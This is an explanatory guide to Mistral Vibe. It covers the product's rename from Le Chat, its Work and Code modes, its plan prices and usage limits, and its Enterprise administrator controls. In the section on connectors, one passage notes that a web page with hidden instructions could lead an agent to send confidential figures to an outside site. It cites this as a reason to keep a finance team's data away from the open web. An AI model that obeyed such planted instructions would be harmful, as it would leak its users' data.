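# Mistral Vibe's pricing and enterprise features compared with ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot

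## What Mistral launched in May 2026

Mistral Vibe is an AI assistant for office work and programming. It is made by Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in April 2023 by three French researchers, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. Mistral trains its own language models and releases many of them as open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and run under a licence. The assistant was called Le Chat until 28 May 2026. It began as a chatbot, but Mistral now sells it as an agent, an AI system that uses other software to carry out tasks with several steps. It competes for business customers with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft Copilot.

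### From Le Chat to Vibe

Mistral opened Le Chat to the public as a beta on 26 February 2024. In the launch post, *Le Chat* (2024), Mistral presented it largely as a showcase for its models and warned that it had no internet access and might give outdated answers. Le Chat Enterprise, a version for companies, existed from the first day, but it had no published price and interested firms had to contact Mistral.

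Mistral then gave Le Chat features similar to its rivals'. According to Mistral's *Changelog*, it added web search with citations, image generation and Canvas, a pane for drafting and editing documents, in November 2024. On 6 February 2025 Mistral released iOS and Android apps and a paid plan, Pro, at $14.99 a month. It added a voice mode in July 2025 and memory of earlier conversations in September.

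The name Vibe comes from a separate coding tool, Mistral Vibe, which Mistral released on 9 December 2025. *Introducing* (2025) describes it as an open-source assistant for the command line, the text window in which programmers type instructions to a computer. It could read a whole codebase, change several files at once and run commands. Version 2.0 came out on 27 January 2026, and Mistral sold it through the paid Le Chat plans, Pro and Team, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches terminal-based coding agent Vibe 2.0*. Subscribers to those plans could therefore use both products on one subscription four months before the products shared a name.

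Work mode, which handles office tasks in today's Vibe, also predates the rename. InfoQ's *Mistral Adds Remote Agents and Work Mode to Le Chat* (2026) covers its release alongside a new model, Mistral Medium 3.5, and coding agents that run in Mistral's cloud instead of on the programmer's machine. The changelog dates the model to 28 April.

### The announcement of 28 May

Mistral announced at its AI Now Summit that it was extending the name of its coding tool, Vibe, to its whole assistant. In *Vibe gets to work* (2026), the company described the assistant as "one agent and one licence across work and code". Existing users kept their plan, settings and history, and the web address and login did not change.

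The announcement included three new things for programmers: a web page called Code mode for starting and supervising cloud coding sessions, an extension for the code editor VS Code, and updates to the command-line tool (CLI). The rest was mostly regrouping. heise's *Mistral's chatbot is now called "Vibe" and gains new capabilities* also makes this point. The single licence changed less than it sounds, since Pro and Team had included the coding tool since January. Buyers did gain a product that is simpler to explain to staff, because accountants and programmers hold the same kind of subscription and open different parts of it.

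When a reporter tried the product on 29 May for heise's *Mistral Vibe* (2026), the free version let users switch between Chat, the old chatbot, and Work. The web version of Code was not open to the public at launch, and Mistral planned to roll it out gradually.

### An office task in Work mode

Suppose a sales manager wants a one-page report every Monday on the firm's largest orders. The information is in an Outlook mailbox, a Slack channel and a SharePoint spreadsheet. With a plain chatbot, the manager would have to paste in the information and copy the answer out. In Work mode, the manager describes the finished report and Vibe fetches the information. Mistral's *Get started with Work* advises users to name the result they want, the sources, the audience and any constraints such as length or deadline.

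Vibe reaches the three programs through connectors, which let it read from or act in other software. Mistral supplies connectors for programs including Google Workspace, Outlook, SharePoint, Slack and GitHub. Users can add their own through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI systems to outside software. If the task needs a program the manager hasn't connected, Vibe asks for the login during the task, though the company's administrator may have blocked that program.

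According to the May announcement, Vibe draws up a plan and waits for the user to approve it before starting work. A panel beside the conversation lists the to-dos, and the user can open any step to see what Vibe sent to a program and what came back. The user can end the run with a stop button or redirect it with a follow-up message, for example if Vibe has picked last year's spreadsheet.

Vibe also requires approval before it changes something outside the conversation, for example by sending an email, posting a message or creating a calendar event. Users can adjust this rule with an "Always allow" switch for each function of a connector. The connector for Linear, a program for tracking software projects, has dozens of functions. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* distinguishes functions that only read from "interactive" ones that create, update, delete, send or post. The manager can therefore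 let Vibe search Slack without approval and still review every message before it is sent.

The draft opens in Canvas for editing. Mistral tells users to check its figures, dates and names against the originals, so checking uses up some of the time saved on gathering information.

To get the report every Monday, the manager sets the prompt to run weekly. Each result appears in the sidebar as an unread conversation, where the manager can ask about it or refine the prompt for the following week. According to Mistral's *Schedule tasks*, the number of schedules a user can keep at once depends on the plan. Scheduling works well for a report that Vibe only has to compile, but it is more awkward if Vibe must also post the report to Slack, since presumably somebody has to be there to approve the post or have set that function to "Always allow" beforehand.

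If the report should follow a house format, the manager can save that format as a skill, a reusable set of instructions that Vibe loads when a task requires it. Some skills come ready-made, but their results were uneven at launch. heise found that one for internal communications supplied templates for newsletters and presentations but could not use the connectors to collect the content.

### A coding task in Code mode

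A programmer at the same firm needs to fix the web shop, which miscalculates a discount and fails an automatic test. The shop's code is in a repository, a store of files and their history, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The programmer opens Code mode, creates a project, connects the repository and starts a session with a short prompt. Mistral's *Get started with Vibe Code Web* recommends a small task and a prompt that names the file or the failing test.

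Mistral then sets up a sandbox, a temporary, isolated computing environment in its cloud that no other session shares. The agent copies the repository into the sandbox and begins a loop, which Mistral describes in *Sessions*. It reads the files relevant to the prompt, plans an action, edits code or runs a command such as the test suite, and reports what happened. If something is unclear, it asks and waits for an answer. Otherwise, it repeats the loop until it finishes or the session reaches a limit.

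The agent puts its changes on a branch, a separate line of changes beside the main code, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge that branch. Colleagues review the changes on GitHub, and any reviews or tests that the firm requires for human work also apply to the agent's. If a reviewer objects, the programmer can paste the comment into the session, and the agent revises the same branch. The agent uses the programmer's GitHub access, so its changes carry the programmer's name.

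Several sessions can run in parallel, and they continue after the programmer shuts the laptop. A session lasts at most 24 hours, but closes sooner if the programmer leaves a question unanswered for three hours. Mistral then deletes the sandbox, but the branch and pull request stay on GitHub.

Mistral's accounts of how users could supervise sessions at launch conflict. According to the announcement, users could manage sensitive actions while a session ran, but Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle* lists approvals, cancellation and interruption for cloud sessions among the features planned for after 28 May. If the latter is correct, programmers could watch a cloud session at launch but could not stop it, and their main safeguard was reviewing the pull request at the end.

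The agent can also work directly on the programmer's computer, through the CLI or the VS Code extension, which is better when a task depends on local files, passwords or services that the cloud sandbox cannot reach. Permission settings matter more here because the agent has access to the machine. Mistral states in *Vibe Code* that the agent asks before sensitive actions such as shell commands but applies file edits without asking, unless the user chooses a stricter setting. In May, however, heise's reporter found that the command-line tool always asked before changing a file, so a firm would do well to check the setting on its own machines. If a job turns out to be long, the /teleport command moves the session from the terminal to the cloud with its history intact.

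### Changes since the launch

The division into three parts lasted less than four months. On 22 September 2026 Mistral began merging Chat and Work into one screen, where a switch between "fast" and "think" sets how much effort Vibe puts into a request. Free, Pro and Team accounts moved first, while Enterprise customers have six months to choose a date, according to Mistral's *Vibe*. Mistral released a desktop app for macOS and Windows on 17 November. It runs coding sessions on the user's computer or in Mistral's cloud. Mistral had not specified which plan the app requires, according to Cornelißen's *Mistral Vibe gibt es jetzt als Desktop-App* (2026). Cloud coding sessions ran on Mistral Medium 3.5 at the May launch, but by 5 December Mistral was showing Vibe with the newer and much larger Mistral Large 4.

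### How companies pay for business AI

Mistral launched Vibe with four plans: Free, Pro, Team and Enterprise. On 28 May 2026, Pro cost US$14.99 a month and Team cost US$24.99 per user a month, before tax and with monthly billing. Both are self-serve plans, meaning customers buy them online at a published price. The price of Enterprise is negotiated.

Vendors usually charge by the seat, which is one person's place in a company's subscription. A firm with 50 seats pays for 50 people, including those who never log in. The bill is easy to predict, but the vendor takes on a risk, since every request uses its computing time and some people make far more requests than others. Agents make usage even more uneven, because a coding agent can work for hours on a single prompt, whereas a chatbot may answer a question in one pass.

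Vendors protect themselves with usage limits, which cap how much a user can do in a given period before access slows, stops or costs extra. According to its documentation, Mistral limits paid users to 100 cloud coding sessions a day and free users, if they have access at all, to two. It also promises paying users up to six times as many messages as the free plan allows, but The Decoder's *Mistral rebrands LeChat as Vibe* points out that Mistral does not publish the free plan's figure. A buyer comparing two seats at similar prices may therefore not know which one allows more use.

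The other unit is the token, a word or part of a word, by which vendors meter the text a model reads and writes. Mistral Large 4 has cost $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens since the end of October 2026, according to Releasebot's *Mistral Release Notes* (2026). Input that the model has recently processed and cached costs only $0.07 per million tokens. This discount matters for agents because they typically resend much of the same material at each step. A coding session that reads two million tokens, three quarters of them from the cache, and writes 100,000 would cost $0.35 for fresh input, about $0.11 for cached input and $0.21 for output, or roughly 67 cents in all. Without the cache, it would cost $1.61. With the cache, two such sessions every working day would cost slightly more per month than a Team seat, and one a week would cost under $3 per month.

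Programmers can pay for Mistral's coding tool through a Pro or Team plan, or pay by the token with a key from Mistral Studio, the company's console for software developers. Vendors also combine the two through pay-as-you-go billing, which charges per token for use beyond what the plan includes. Work can then continue past the plan's limit, but the bill is no longer fixed, so a company that allows this usually wants a spending cap.

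Larger customers often negotiate a contract instead of paying list prices. The price then depends on the number of seats and on what the customer asks for, which in Mistral's case can include a custom deployment, models trained for the customer and help from Mistral's staff. These contracts are hard to compare from outside because two firms of the same size may pay quite different amounts for nominally the same plan.

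## The Free, Pro and Team plans

Vibe has a Free plan, a Pro plan for individuals and a Team plan for colleagues. The Pro and Team prices were the same in October 2026 as on 28 May, though Mistral's *Pricing* listed some new benefits in October. All prices in the table are in US dollars before tax.

| Plan | Price at launch, May 2026 | Included at launch | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited messages, web searches and uploads; no new Canvas documents or cloud coding | $0; limited coding sessions; over 100 connectors; apparently up to 5 scheduled tasks |
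| Pro | $14.99 a month; about $11.99 with annual billing | Up to 6 times Free's messages, 5 times its web searches and 40 times its images; 15 GB of storage | Same price, multiples and storage; apparently unlimited scheduled tasks; spreadsheets and slides; probably $25.50 a month in API credits |
| Student (Education) | About half the Pro price | Pro at a discount | $5.99 a month; probably $15 a month in API credits |
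| Team | $24.99 per user a month; $19.99 with annual billing | Same multiples as Pro; 30 GB of storage per user; admin tools, domain verification, data export | Same price, multiples and storage; apparently unlimited scheduled tasks; no stated API credits |

Mistral takes 20% off both Pro and Team for annual billing. *Mistral Vibe Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a page in a software directory, lists the same $14.99 starting price, checked on 10 November. Only the student price seems to have changed. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, listed it at $6.99 in May, shortly before the rename, and by October it was $5.99.

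The API credits, which pay for requests that software rather than a person sends to a model, are the least clear part of the October offer. Mistral's description of Pro has two lists of benefits, one with $25.50 of credits a month and the other with $15. The description also has an option for the Education plan, so the larger sum probably belongs to Pro and the smaller to Education. Mistral does not tie either amount to monthly or annual billing. A third figure, $50 a month, appears beside the number of users under Team and is most likely the rounded price of two Team seats, $49.98, rather than a credit.

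Private subscribers may have trouble spending the credits on the API. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports in *VAT Added at Billing Country Rate* (2026) that Mistral restricted the API and Mistral Studio to business customers on 8 August 2026. People with personal accounts kept Vibe and can presumably still use the allowance for coding there, but anyone considering Pro for its API credits may want to check their account type first.

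### Why the published prices differ

heise, a German technology site, gave two sets of prices in the week of the launch. Its news article had Pro at €17.99 and Team at €29.99, while heise's test of the product had them at €14.99 and €24.99. The difference is tax. Adding 20% to the lower prices gives the higher ones to the cent, and 20% is the French rate of value added tax (VAT). At the German rate of 19%, Pro would cost €17.84 and Team €29.74.

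Mistral's prices are quoted both with and without tax because its terms differ by region. Prices include VAT at the rate of the customer's billing country under Mistral's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026). They exclude tax, which Mistral adds when the customer subscribes, under its *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* (2025). heise's news desk therefore probably saw a price that included French VAT, although a customer in Germany should pay the German rate.

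The Decoder reported prices of €14.99 and €24.99 before tax, the same numbers that Mistral charges in dollars. Customers who pay in euros therefore pay more than those who pay in dollars whenever the euro is worth more than the dollar.

Prices before tax are usually the more useful comparison for a company, because a VAT-registered business can normally recover the tax. The business should enter its VAT number before the first payment, because the number will appear on future invoices, while changing the details on a past invoice requires contacting support, according to Mistral's *Invoices*.

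### Le Chat's prices under a new name

Earlier sources contradict The Decoder's report at the launch that the pricing was new. Pro had cost $14.99 since February 2025. When Mistral brought Vibe 2.0 to its paid plans in January 2026, AIgazine listed Pro at $14.99 and Team at $24.99 per seat. Tech Jacks Solutions listed the same prices in May, along with $19.99 for Team on annual billing. Mistral's 2025 help page *How can I upgrade or cancel my le Chat's subscription?* already offered the 20% annual discount.

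The allowances also look the same. Mistral's *What is the difference between le Chat Free, Pro, Team, and Enterprise?*, which predates the rename, compares the plans feature by feature. Pro users got up to six times the free plan's messages and up to 40 times its daily allowance for one feature, evidently image generation. Team users got the same multiples as Pro users for every feature. Mistral was still using the multiples six, five and 40 in October 2026.

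Pro and Team prices did not change with the launch, so a new subscriber in June paid the same as a Le Chat subscriber had paid in April.

### Limits without numbers

The Decoder's main complaint was that Mistral had not published the free allowance on which these multiples are based. heise made the same complaint, and so did TechRadar's *Mistral Vibe review*, published in July 2026 after several weeks of testing on the Pro plan.

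Another weakness of the multiples is that if Mistral halved the free allowance, it would also halve what Pro and Team subscribers could count on, without changing its description of the paid plans. In its old comparison of the plans, Mistral called the limits indicative and said they might change. Its consumer terms refer customers to the pricing page for the limits, where they are given as multiples.

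TechRadar put the free allowance at around 25 messages a day. That would mean up to 150 a day on Pro or Team, or about one every three minutes over an eight-hour day, which should be enough for most office workers. The estimate is uncertain because TechRadar's reviewer used third-party analyses where Mistral's documentation was unclear. Tech Jacks Solutions had already published the same figure in May, calling it a soft cap, so the two may well have a common origin.

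A daily allowance can also come with a limit over a shorter period. Before the rename, free users' limits reset every three hours, and Mistral could also apply a daily maximum. For the feature with the 40-fold daily allowance, paid users could use only 15 times the free amount in any three hours, so a designer who needed many pictures in one morning might have had to stop well before reaching the daily total. These intervals illustrate how the limits work, but Mistral may have changed them since.

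Besides the storage figures and the daily limit on cloud coding sessions, Mistral lists up to 1,000 project folders on the paid plans. It also allows 150 "Flash answers", a fast-response feature, a day on Pro and 200 on Team. The Pro figure is six times 25, which lends TechRadar's estimate a little support, though Mistral does not explain how it chose the figure. Coding has a monthly budget, but Mistral shows users only the percentage they have used, not the total.

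TechRadar also judged the free plan too restricted for a fair trial. A firm would learn more by buying a month of Pro for a few people with different jobs and noting whether and when they hit a limit. This costs $14.99 per person, and anyone who cancels within 14 days of the first purchase may get a refund. The results should also apply to Team, because its main multiples are the same.

### What Team adds for $10

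Team costs two thirds more per month than Pro, but its stated allowance for messages, web searches and images is the same. In October Mistral advertised Team with "even higher limits" and "even faster responses", yet its detailed comparison listed the same multiples for both plans. The only higher usage quota it quantified for Team was an extra 50 Flash answers a day. So heise, which described the quotas as almost the same, was slightly more accurate than The Decoder, which described them as identical.

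The Team plan mainly adds administrative features. The company gets one bill for all its seats and can set permissions by role (role-based access control), verify that it owns its email domain, and export its data. Staff share a workspace, and each has 30 GB of storage instead of 15 GB.

Another advantage of Team before the rename was that its users could connect Google Drive and SharePoint, whereas Mistral listed only Gmail and Google Calendar for Pro. By October Mistral was advertising more than 100 connectors even on the free plan, though it still listed "knowledge connectors" among its team and enterprise features. A firm that wants Team for access to its shared files could first test whether Pro already provides it.

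The alternative to Team is a separate Pro subscription for each employee, since Mistral's consumer terms forbid account sharing. Employees who subscribed through the App Store, Google Play or a mobile carrier such as Orange have to manage their subscriptions there, and someone at the firm has to collect the receipts. When an employee leaves, the firm presumably loses the account and the work in it, unless it has arranged otherwise.

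TechRadar doubted that Team was worth the money for groups of fewer than ten. With monthly billing, it costs an extra $600 a year for five people and $1,200 for ten. Five partners in a small practice who all expect to stay and already keep their files elsewhere would get little for their $600, but a shop with five employees and high turnover might reasonably pay it to keep control of staff accounts. Headcount is therefore only a rough guide. The Decoder's test is more useful because it considers whether the firm needs to manage a team, not how much its staff use the product.

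Team may offer too little for larger firms. Mistral reserves audit logs of user activity and single sign-on through the company's own identity system for Enterprise. A firm whose security rules require either can't use the Team plan, which is $24.99 a seat.

### When the included usage runs out

Under the consumer terms, a person who uses up an allowance loses access until the limit resets or they buy a higher plan. Upgrading from Pro to Team is unlikely to help an accountant who has run out of messages, because the stated allowance is the same on both plans. Waiting may be the only option, since Mistral's documentation describes pay-as-you-go as a way to extend coding and API use, not ordinary messages.

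Mistral's *Subscription* describes a monthly allowance shared by Vibe's coding tools, the API and Studio. A firm's own software running on Mistral's API therefore uses the same allowance as its programmers. Once the allowance runs out, coding can stop until the next billing period unless an administrator has enabled pay-as-you-go.

In August 2026 Mistral described use beyond the allowance simply as billed per token, but by November customers had to buy credits in advance. According to Mistral's *Billing*, as of early December, extra requests on a self-serve plan fail once the credits reach zero. Mistral emails the firm's administrators when 80% of the last top-up is gone. The balance can dip slightly below zero because Mistral takes a short time to process usage, and the excess goes on the next invoice.

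Prepayment protects a firm from a large surprise bill, but usage can stop suddenly when the balance runs out. Automatic recharge removes most of that risk. The administrator sets a threshold, and when the balance falls below it, Mistral charges the firm's card and adds a chosen amount. Because the bill can then grow again, Mistral also provides a monthly cap on spending beyond the plan. Mistral's *Usage and limits* describes further caps for each workspace, a subdivision of the company's account with its own members. A firm could put its programmers and an experimental project in separate workspaces and cap the project's spending so that it doesn't use up the programmers' budget.

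Mistral deducts credits with tax included but applies spending limits before tax. If a French firm buys €600 of credits and sets a €600 limit, the credits pay for only €500 of usage at 20% VAT, and coding stops €100 short of the limit. To use the full €600, the firm would need €720 of credits.

Programmers can also use up the allowance by accident. The command-line coding tool uses a key, a string of characters that identifies the account to Mistral. If someone copies that key into an automated script, the script draws on the plan's coding budget, and the plan can stop working until the next billing period. Mistral advises customers to create a separate pay-as-you-go key for automation.

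### The bill for a firm of 50

A firm that buys Team seats for 50 employees would pay $1,249.50 a month, or $14,994 a year, with monthly billing. With annual billing, it would pay $11,994 upfront. These prices exclude tax and usage beyond the plan.

Annual billing saves the firm $3,000 if it uses all 50 seats for the full year. Ten monthly payments come to $12,495, so annual billing becomes cheaper from the tenth month. If ten of the 50 people never use Vibe, the firm could instead buy 40 seats with monthly billing for $11,995 a year, almost exactly the price of 50 seats billed annually. After the 14-day refund period, a customer who cancels keeps the plan until the end of the billing period but generally gets no money back. A firm unsure of its needs could start with monthly billing and switch once it knows how many seats it uses.

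Fifty separate Pro subscriptions would cost $8,994 a year with monthly billing, $6,000 less than Team. If an hour of an administrator's time costs the firm $50, Team would have to save ten hours a month to make up the difference. That is plausible with 50 accounts and regular staff changes, but far from certain. Most firms of this size would probably want control over the accounts even if Team saved slightly less time than that.

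The coding bill is harder to predict. Suppose ten of the employees are programmers, and each runs two cloud sessions on each of 21 working days. At the 67 cents a session calculated earlier from Mistral Large 4's prices, they would use about $280 of tokens a month. The Team plan's included usage would cover some of this, but the firm cannot calculate how much because Mistral doesn't give the allowance in dollars. At ten sessions a day each, the programmers would use about $1,400 of tokens a month, which is more than the firm pays for all 50 seats.

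## The Enterprise plan and administrator controls

The firm of 50 should work out which administrator controls it needs before asking Mistral for an Enterprise quote, since the Team plan already includes some of them.

The administrator manages Vibe in the Admin Panel, a website that also covers Mistral Studio. The firm's account there is called an organisation, and its employees are called members. The table shows which plan each control requires and when customers could first use it. "At launch" means the control existed on 28 May 2026.

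| Control | Purpose | Plan | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain verification | Proves that the firm owns its email domain | Team or Enterprise | At launch |
| Single sign-on (SSO) | Lets staff log in with their company account | Enterprise | At launch, except on mobile |
| SCIM provisioning | Copies users and groups from the company's directory | Enterprise, because it requires SSO | Private preview in November 2026 |
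| Roles | Set what each person may do | Team or Enterprise | At launch |
| Workspaces | Separate teams and their data | Not stated | At launch |
| Spending limits | Cap the monthly bill for extra use | Not stated | At launch |
| Audit logs | Record who did what | Enterprise | At launch |
| Admin API | Lets the firm's own software do administrative work | Enterprise, on request | Preview in November 2026 |
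| Connector switches for the whole organisation | Turn a connector on or off for everyone | Team or Enterprise | At launch |
| Connector controls by workspace and function | Give teams different access | Not stated | 24 June 2026 |
| Service accounts | Give automated jobs their own identity | Not stated | By 24 June 2026 |

"Not stated" in the table means that Mistral doesn't specify a plan in its instructions for that control, so a Team customer should check its Admin Panel before relying on it. Most of these controls predate the Vibe name. Mistral's *What features are included in le Chat Enterprise?*, written before the rename, lists SSO, audit logs, roles, workspaces and usage limits.

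### Logging in with a company account

The administrator starts by proving that the firm owns its email domain. Without this check, a stranger could claim the domain and decide how the firm's employees log in. Mistral generates a code, and the administrator adds it to the domain's DNS records, which are public settings that only someone in control of the domain can edit. Mistral looks for the code about every 20 minutes and usually finds it within a day.

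The code has to stay in the records afterwards. If someone deletes it, Mistral emails the administrators and removes the domain after ten days, according to its *Configure SSO and domain verification*. Logins that depend on the domain then stop working.

Team customers can now turn on email domain authentication, which lets anyone with a company email address join the organisation without an individual invitation. It controls only who may join. Employees still have a separate Mistral password, according to Mistral's *Email domain authentication*, and they may forget it or reuse one from another site.

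Enterprise customers can replace that password with SSO. Mistral uses SAML, a standard that lets one system confirm a user's identity to another. The administrator creates an entry for Mistral in the firm's identity provider, the system that holds staff accounts, such as Microsoft Entra ID, Google Workspace or Okta. They then copy two addresses from Mistral into the identity provider, and a block of settings from the identity provider into Mistral.

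From then on, an accountant who opens Vibe enters only a work email address. Mistral redirects them to the firm's login page, where the identity provider verifies their identity and sends them back to Vibe. If the firm requires a code from a phone for its other programs, it can require one here too.

Mistral estimates that set-up takes 20 minutes, though the DNS change may take longer to appear. If a firm later turns SSO off, employees have to set a password or get a new invitation. Mistral's *Single sign-on (SSO)* lists OpenID Connect, another common login standard, as unsupported. In May 2026 Mistral said SSO was unavailable on mobile. The newer instructions do not mention this restriction, so a firm whose staff use the phone app should test SSO on it before switching everyone over.

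### Joiners and leavers

Once SSO is on, Mistral creates an account for each employee at the first login. It can also assign a seat automatically if one is free. It does not buy extra seats, so when none are free, a new employee has an account but no seat until the administrator buys another or takes one back from a colleague.

Aalborg University in Denmark manages its seats in a similar way. Researchers apply for access, log in through the university's SSO and receive a seat. The university does not guarantee everyone a seat and may reassign unused seats, according to its *Tokens and Seats*.

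With SSO alone, Mistral doesn't learn that an employee has left or changed department. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard for copying users and groups from the identity provider, solves this. Mistral's version was still in private preview in November 2026, so a buyer who needs it should get a commitment from Mistral before signing. Firms with access can start with a dry run, which Mistral's *Beta Admin Scim Endpoints* describes as a preview of every change without applying it. The preview could show, for example, that a badly configured group would remove a whole department's access.

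Without SCIM, the administrator has to remove a departing member's access manually. Blocking the person in the identity provider prevents new logins, but any API keys they created presumably still work. Deactivating the member in the Admin Panel ends both kinds of access. According to Mistral's *User management*, deactivation signs the person out, deletes their keys and frees the seat, but keeps their conversations and files. Administrators can deactivate anyone whose email address is on a verified domain, so this should work on Team as well.

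The panel also has a Remove button, which Mistral intends for outsiders such as contractors. It is a poor choice for departing employees, because a removed person who can still log in through the firm's SSO may be able to rejoin the organisation.

### Roles and workspaces

Roles limit the damage that a careless employee or a stolen account can do. An organisation has three roles. Members use the products. People with the Billing role see invoices, payment methods and usage but can't invite anyone or change settings, which would suit a bookkeeper. Admins control everything, including security.

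Each workspace also has its own set of roles. The User role gives access to Vibe, Developer gives access to Studio, and Contributor gives access to both plus the coding tool. New members are Contributors by default, so to limit an accountant to Vibe, the administrator has to replace that role with User. Adding User without removing Contributor would change nothing, because a person with several roles has the permissions of all of them, according to Mistral's *Roles and permissions (RBAC)*. Roles are separate from seats, so an employee may need both the right role and a paid seat to use a product.

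Workspaces keep one team's work apart from another's. Conversations, projects, skills, scheduled tasks and connector logins belong to the workspace where someone created them, and employees switch workspaces from a menu in Vibe. According to Mistral's *Workspaces in Vibe*, the administrator can turn off web search, image generation, memory or Work mode for one workspace. The administrator can also have Mistral delete that workspace's chats after 30, 90, 180 or 365 days.

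An organisation can have up to 500 active workspaces, but a firm of 50 could probably manage with a few, such as one for finance, one for the programmers and the default workspace for everyone else. Archiving a workspace permanently removes all members' access, according to Mistral's *Create your first Workspace*, so the firm should consider carefully before doing it. Organisation admins have full access to every workspace, including those they haven't joined, so a firm that handles payroll or personnel matters in Vibe should appoint few admins.

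### Connectors for a finance team

At launch, administrators could turn each connector on or off only for the whole organisation, according to Mistral's *Managing my team's Connectors as an Administrator*. To block Google Drive for one team, a firm had to block it for everyone. Mistral then also deleted its search index of the files, and rebuilding one could take hours.

On 24 June 2026 Mistral added separate settings for each workspace and for each function within a connector. Mistral's announcement, *Bringing more control over your connectors* (2026), gives the example of a finance workspace that can reach internal data but not the open web, while engineers can use developer tools and the internet. Keeping internal data separate from the open web makes sense because an agent with access to both could send confidential figures to an outside site, either by mistake or because a web page contained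 hidden instructions for the agent.

To set this up, the administrator turns off web search in the finance workspace and allows the connector for the firm's accounting data there. Some connectors, such as the one for the search service Tavily, also reach the web, so the administrator has to block those too.

Suppose the finance team keeps its old reports in a knowledge base, a searchable store of documents. Vibe should be able to search the reports but never delete them. Mistral's *Connectors* describes three settings for each workspace: "Allowed" makes every function available, "Blocked" turns the connector off, and "Restricted" permits only the functions that the administrator selects. The administrator chooses "Restricted" and leaves out the delete_file function. Vibe can still search the reports. It can't delete them, even for an accountant who has clicked "Always allow" for everything,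 because the administrator's setting removes that function.

The accountants could get around this setup by switching to the default workspace, since administrators cannot remove members from it. If that workspace has both web search and the accounting connector, the accountants can combine the two. The administrator should therefore block the accounting connector there as well.

Connectors are also supposed to respect the permissions in the original program, so an employee who can't open a SharePoint folder shouldn't be able to read it through Vibe. GitHub and Slack need more care because an administrator can connect them once for the whole organisation, which lets members use them through Mistral without logging in individually. Employees might then see channels or code that their own accounts can't open, depending on what the shared connection can access.

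The June update also let users link several accounts, such as a personal and a work mailbox, to one connector. It also brought connectors to the coding agent under the same administrator rules. A tool for diagnosing failed connections was still in public preview.

### Automated jobs

Suppose one of the firm's programmers writes a nightly job that reads new orders from the customer database and updates a project tracker. The simplest way to connect it to Mistral is with the programmer's own API key. If the programmer leaves and the administrator deactivates the account, Mistral deletes the key and the job stops. Until then, the job's changes to the tracker can appear in the audit log as if the programmer had made them personally. The job may also be able to use the programmer's private connectors, such as a mailbox unrelated to the orders.

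A service account avoids these problems. It gives a piece of software its own name, roles and credentials, and it belongs to a workspace instead of a person. A new service account can do nothing until a workspace admin gives it a role, according to Mistral's *Service accounts*. Its API keys work only with connectors shared with the workspace, so the job can't reach anyone's private mailbox. Mistral mentioned service accounts in its June announcement, but it is unclear whether they existed at the May launch.

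A service account can log in with an API key or with short-lived tokens that the firm's own computing system signs. Mistral recommends tokens where the firm can use them, because a stolen key works until it expires or somebody deletes it. For scripts and development work, Mistral still recommends a personal key. Since June, the person creating a key can choose whether it can access private connectors. By default, it can access only shared connectors, and nobody can change the choice later, according to Mistral's *API keys*.

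Every key draws on the organisation's plan and its workspace's quota, so giving the job a separate identity does not give it a separate budget. According to Mistral's documentation on API keys, customers also cannot create the separate pay-as-you-go key that Mistral recommends for automation. The firm therefore still needs a separate, capped workspace to control the job's cost.

### Spending limits

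If the organisation reaches its monthly spending limit, Mistral may suspend API access until the next month or until an admin raises the limit. A faulty overnight job could therefore stop the organisation's other software that uses Mistral's models.

With an overall limit of $1,000, the administrator could cap the programmers' workspace at $700, the night job's at $200 and everyone else's at $100. These caps add up to $1,000, so no workspace can use up another's share. Mistral requires only that each workspace's limit be no higher than the organisation's, so the administrator has to check that the combined limits don't exceed it.

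The Admin Panel breaks spending down by day, model and workspace, but not by employee. To find unused seats, the firm would need figures for each employee, which Enterprise customers can get through the Admin API. According to Mistral's *Usage metrics with the Admin API*, these figures include how many messages each person sent and when they sent the last one. If ten employees haven't used Vibe for two months, the firm can give their seats to others or buy fewer next time.

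### Audit logs

Administrators can search the audit log, where each entry contains the time, the person or software responsible, the action and what it affected. For example, if a customer list appears at a public web address and the firm suspects that an employee shared a Vibe conversation, the administrator can look up which account turned on public sharing and when.

Mistral's *Audit logs reference* lists well over a hundred kinds of event, including logins, role changes, new spending limits, connector calls and changes to whether Mistral may train on the firm's data. The log can therefore show what an agent did as well as what an employee did, such as Vibe calling a function in Slack. But it has no field for the text of a conversation, so the administrator may have to look elsewhere to learn why the agent made the call.

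Mistral turns audit logs on automatically for Enterprise customers. Mistral's *Audit logs* lists the lack of an export function as a limitation, which matters to firms that collect logs from all their systems in one place to look for attacks. These firms can retrieve the entries through the Admin API, but Mistral must first grant them access.

### Which plan includes the Admin API

The Admin API lets a firm's own software create users in bulk, put them in groups and assign each group to a workspace, which an administrator would otherwise do by clicking through the panel. For 50 employees this saves perhaps an afternoon, but a company with thousands could hardly manage without the API or SCIM.

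Mistral has published conflicting accounts of who can use the Admin API. In July 2026, Mistral's *Admin overview* listed it as available to both Team and Enterprise customers. By late November, Mistral's *Admin API overview* restricted it to Enterprise customers, who had to request access from Mistral's staff. The November version is newer and more specific, so the Team plan probably does not include the API. The API was also still in preview, so firms may later need to change software they build on it.

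An Enterprise Account, available only on Mistral's Enterprise plan, links several organisations under one administration. A parent company might use it to keep two subsidiaries more separate than workspaces would.

### What else the contract includes

Much of what Mistral sells under the Enterprise name is customization and self-hosting rather than administrator controls. Customers can buy models, agents and workflows built for them, run Vibe on their own servers, or buy a white-label version that carries their brand instead of Mistral's.

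*Mistral AI Enterprise Suite*, a listing in AWS's software marketplace, offers a dedicated team of Mistral engineers that helps the customer choose a project, builds it, connects it to the customer's systems and trains the customer's staff to take over. The listing covers work with Mistral Studio, so a firm that only wants Vibe for its office staff probably doesn't need it.

Enterprise also comes with dedicated support and a negotiated service-level agreement (SLA), a promise about how reliably the service will run. The *Mistral AI Enterprise Contract Guide*, from Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises on such contracts, puts the standard promise at 99.9% availability, or at most about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Mistral itself mentions only custom SLAs. The 99.9% figure is for the API, so a firm that mainly uses the Vibe app may want to ask whether it covers the app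 too.

Usage limits are also negotiable. Before the rename, Mistral listed Enterprise allowances as "custom", so the firm can ask Mistral for exact figures instead of multiples of the free plan's limits.

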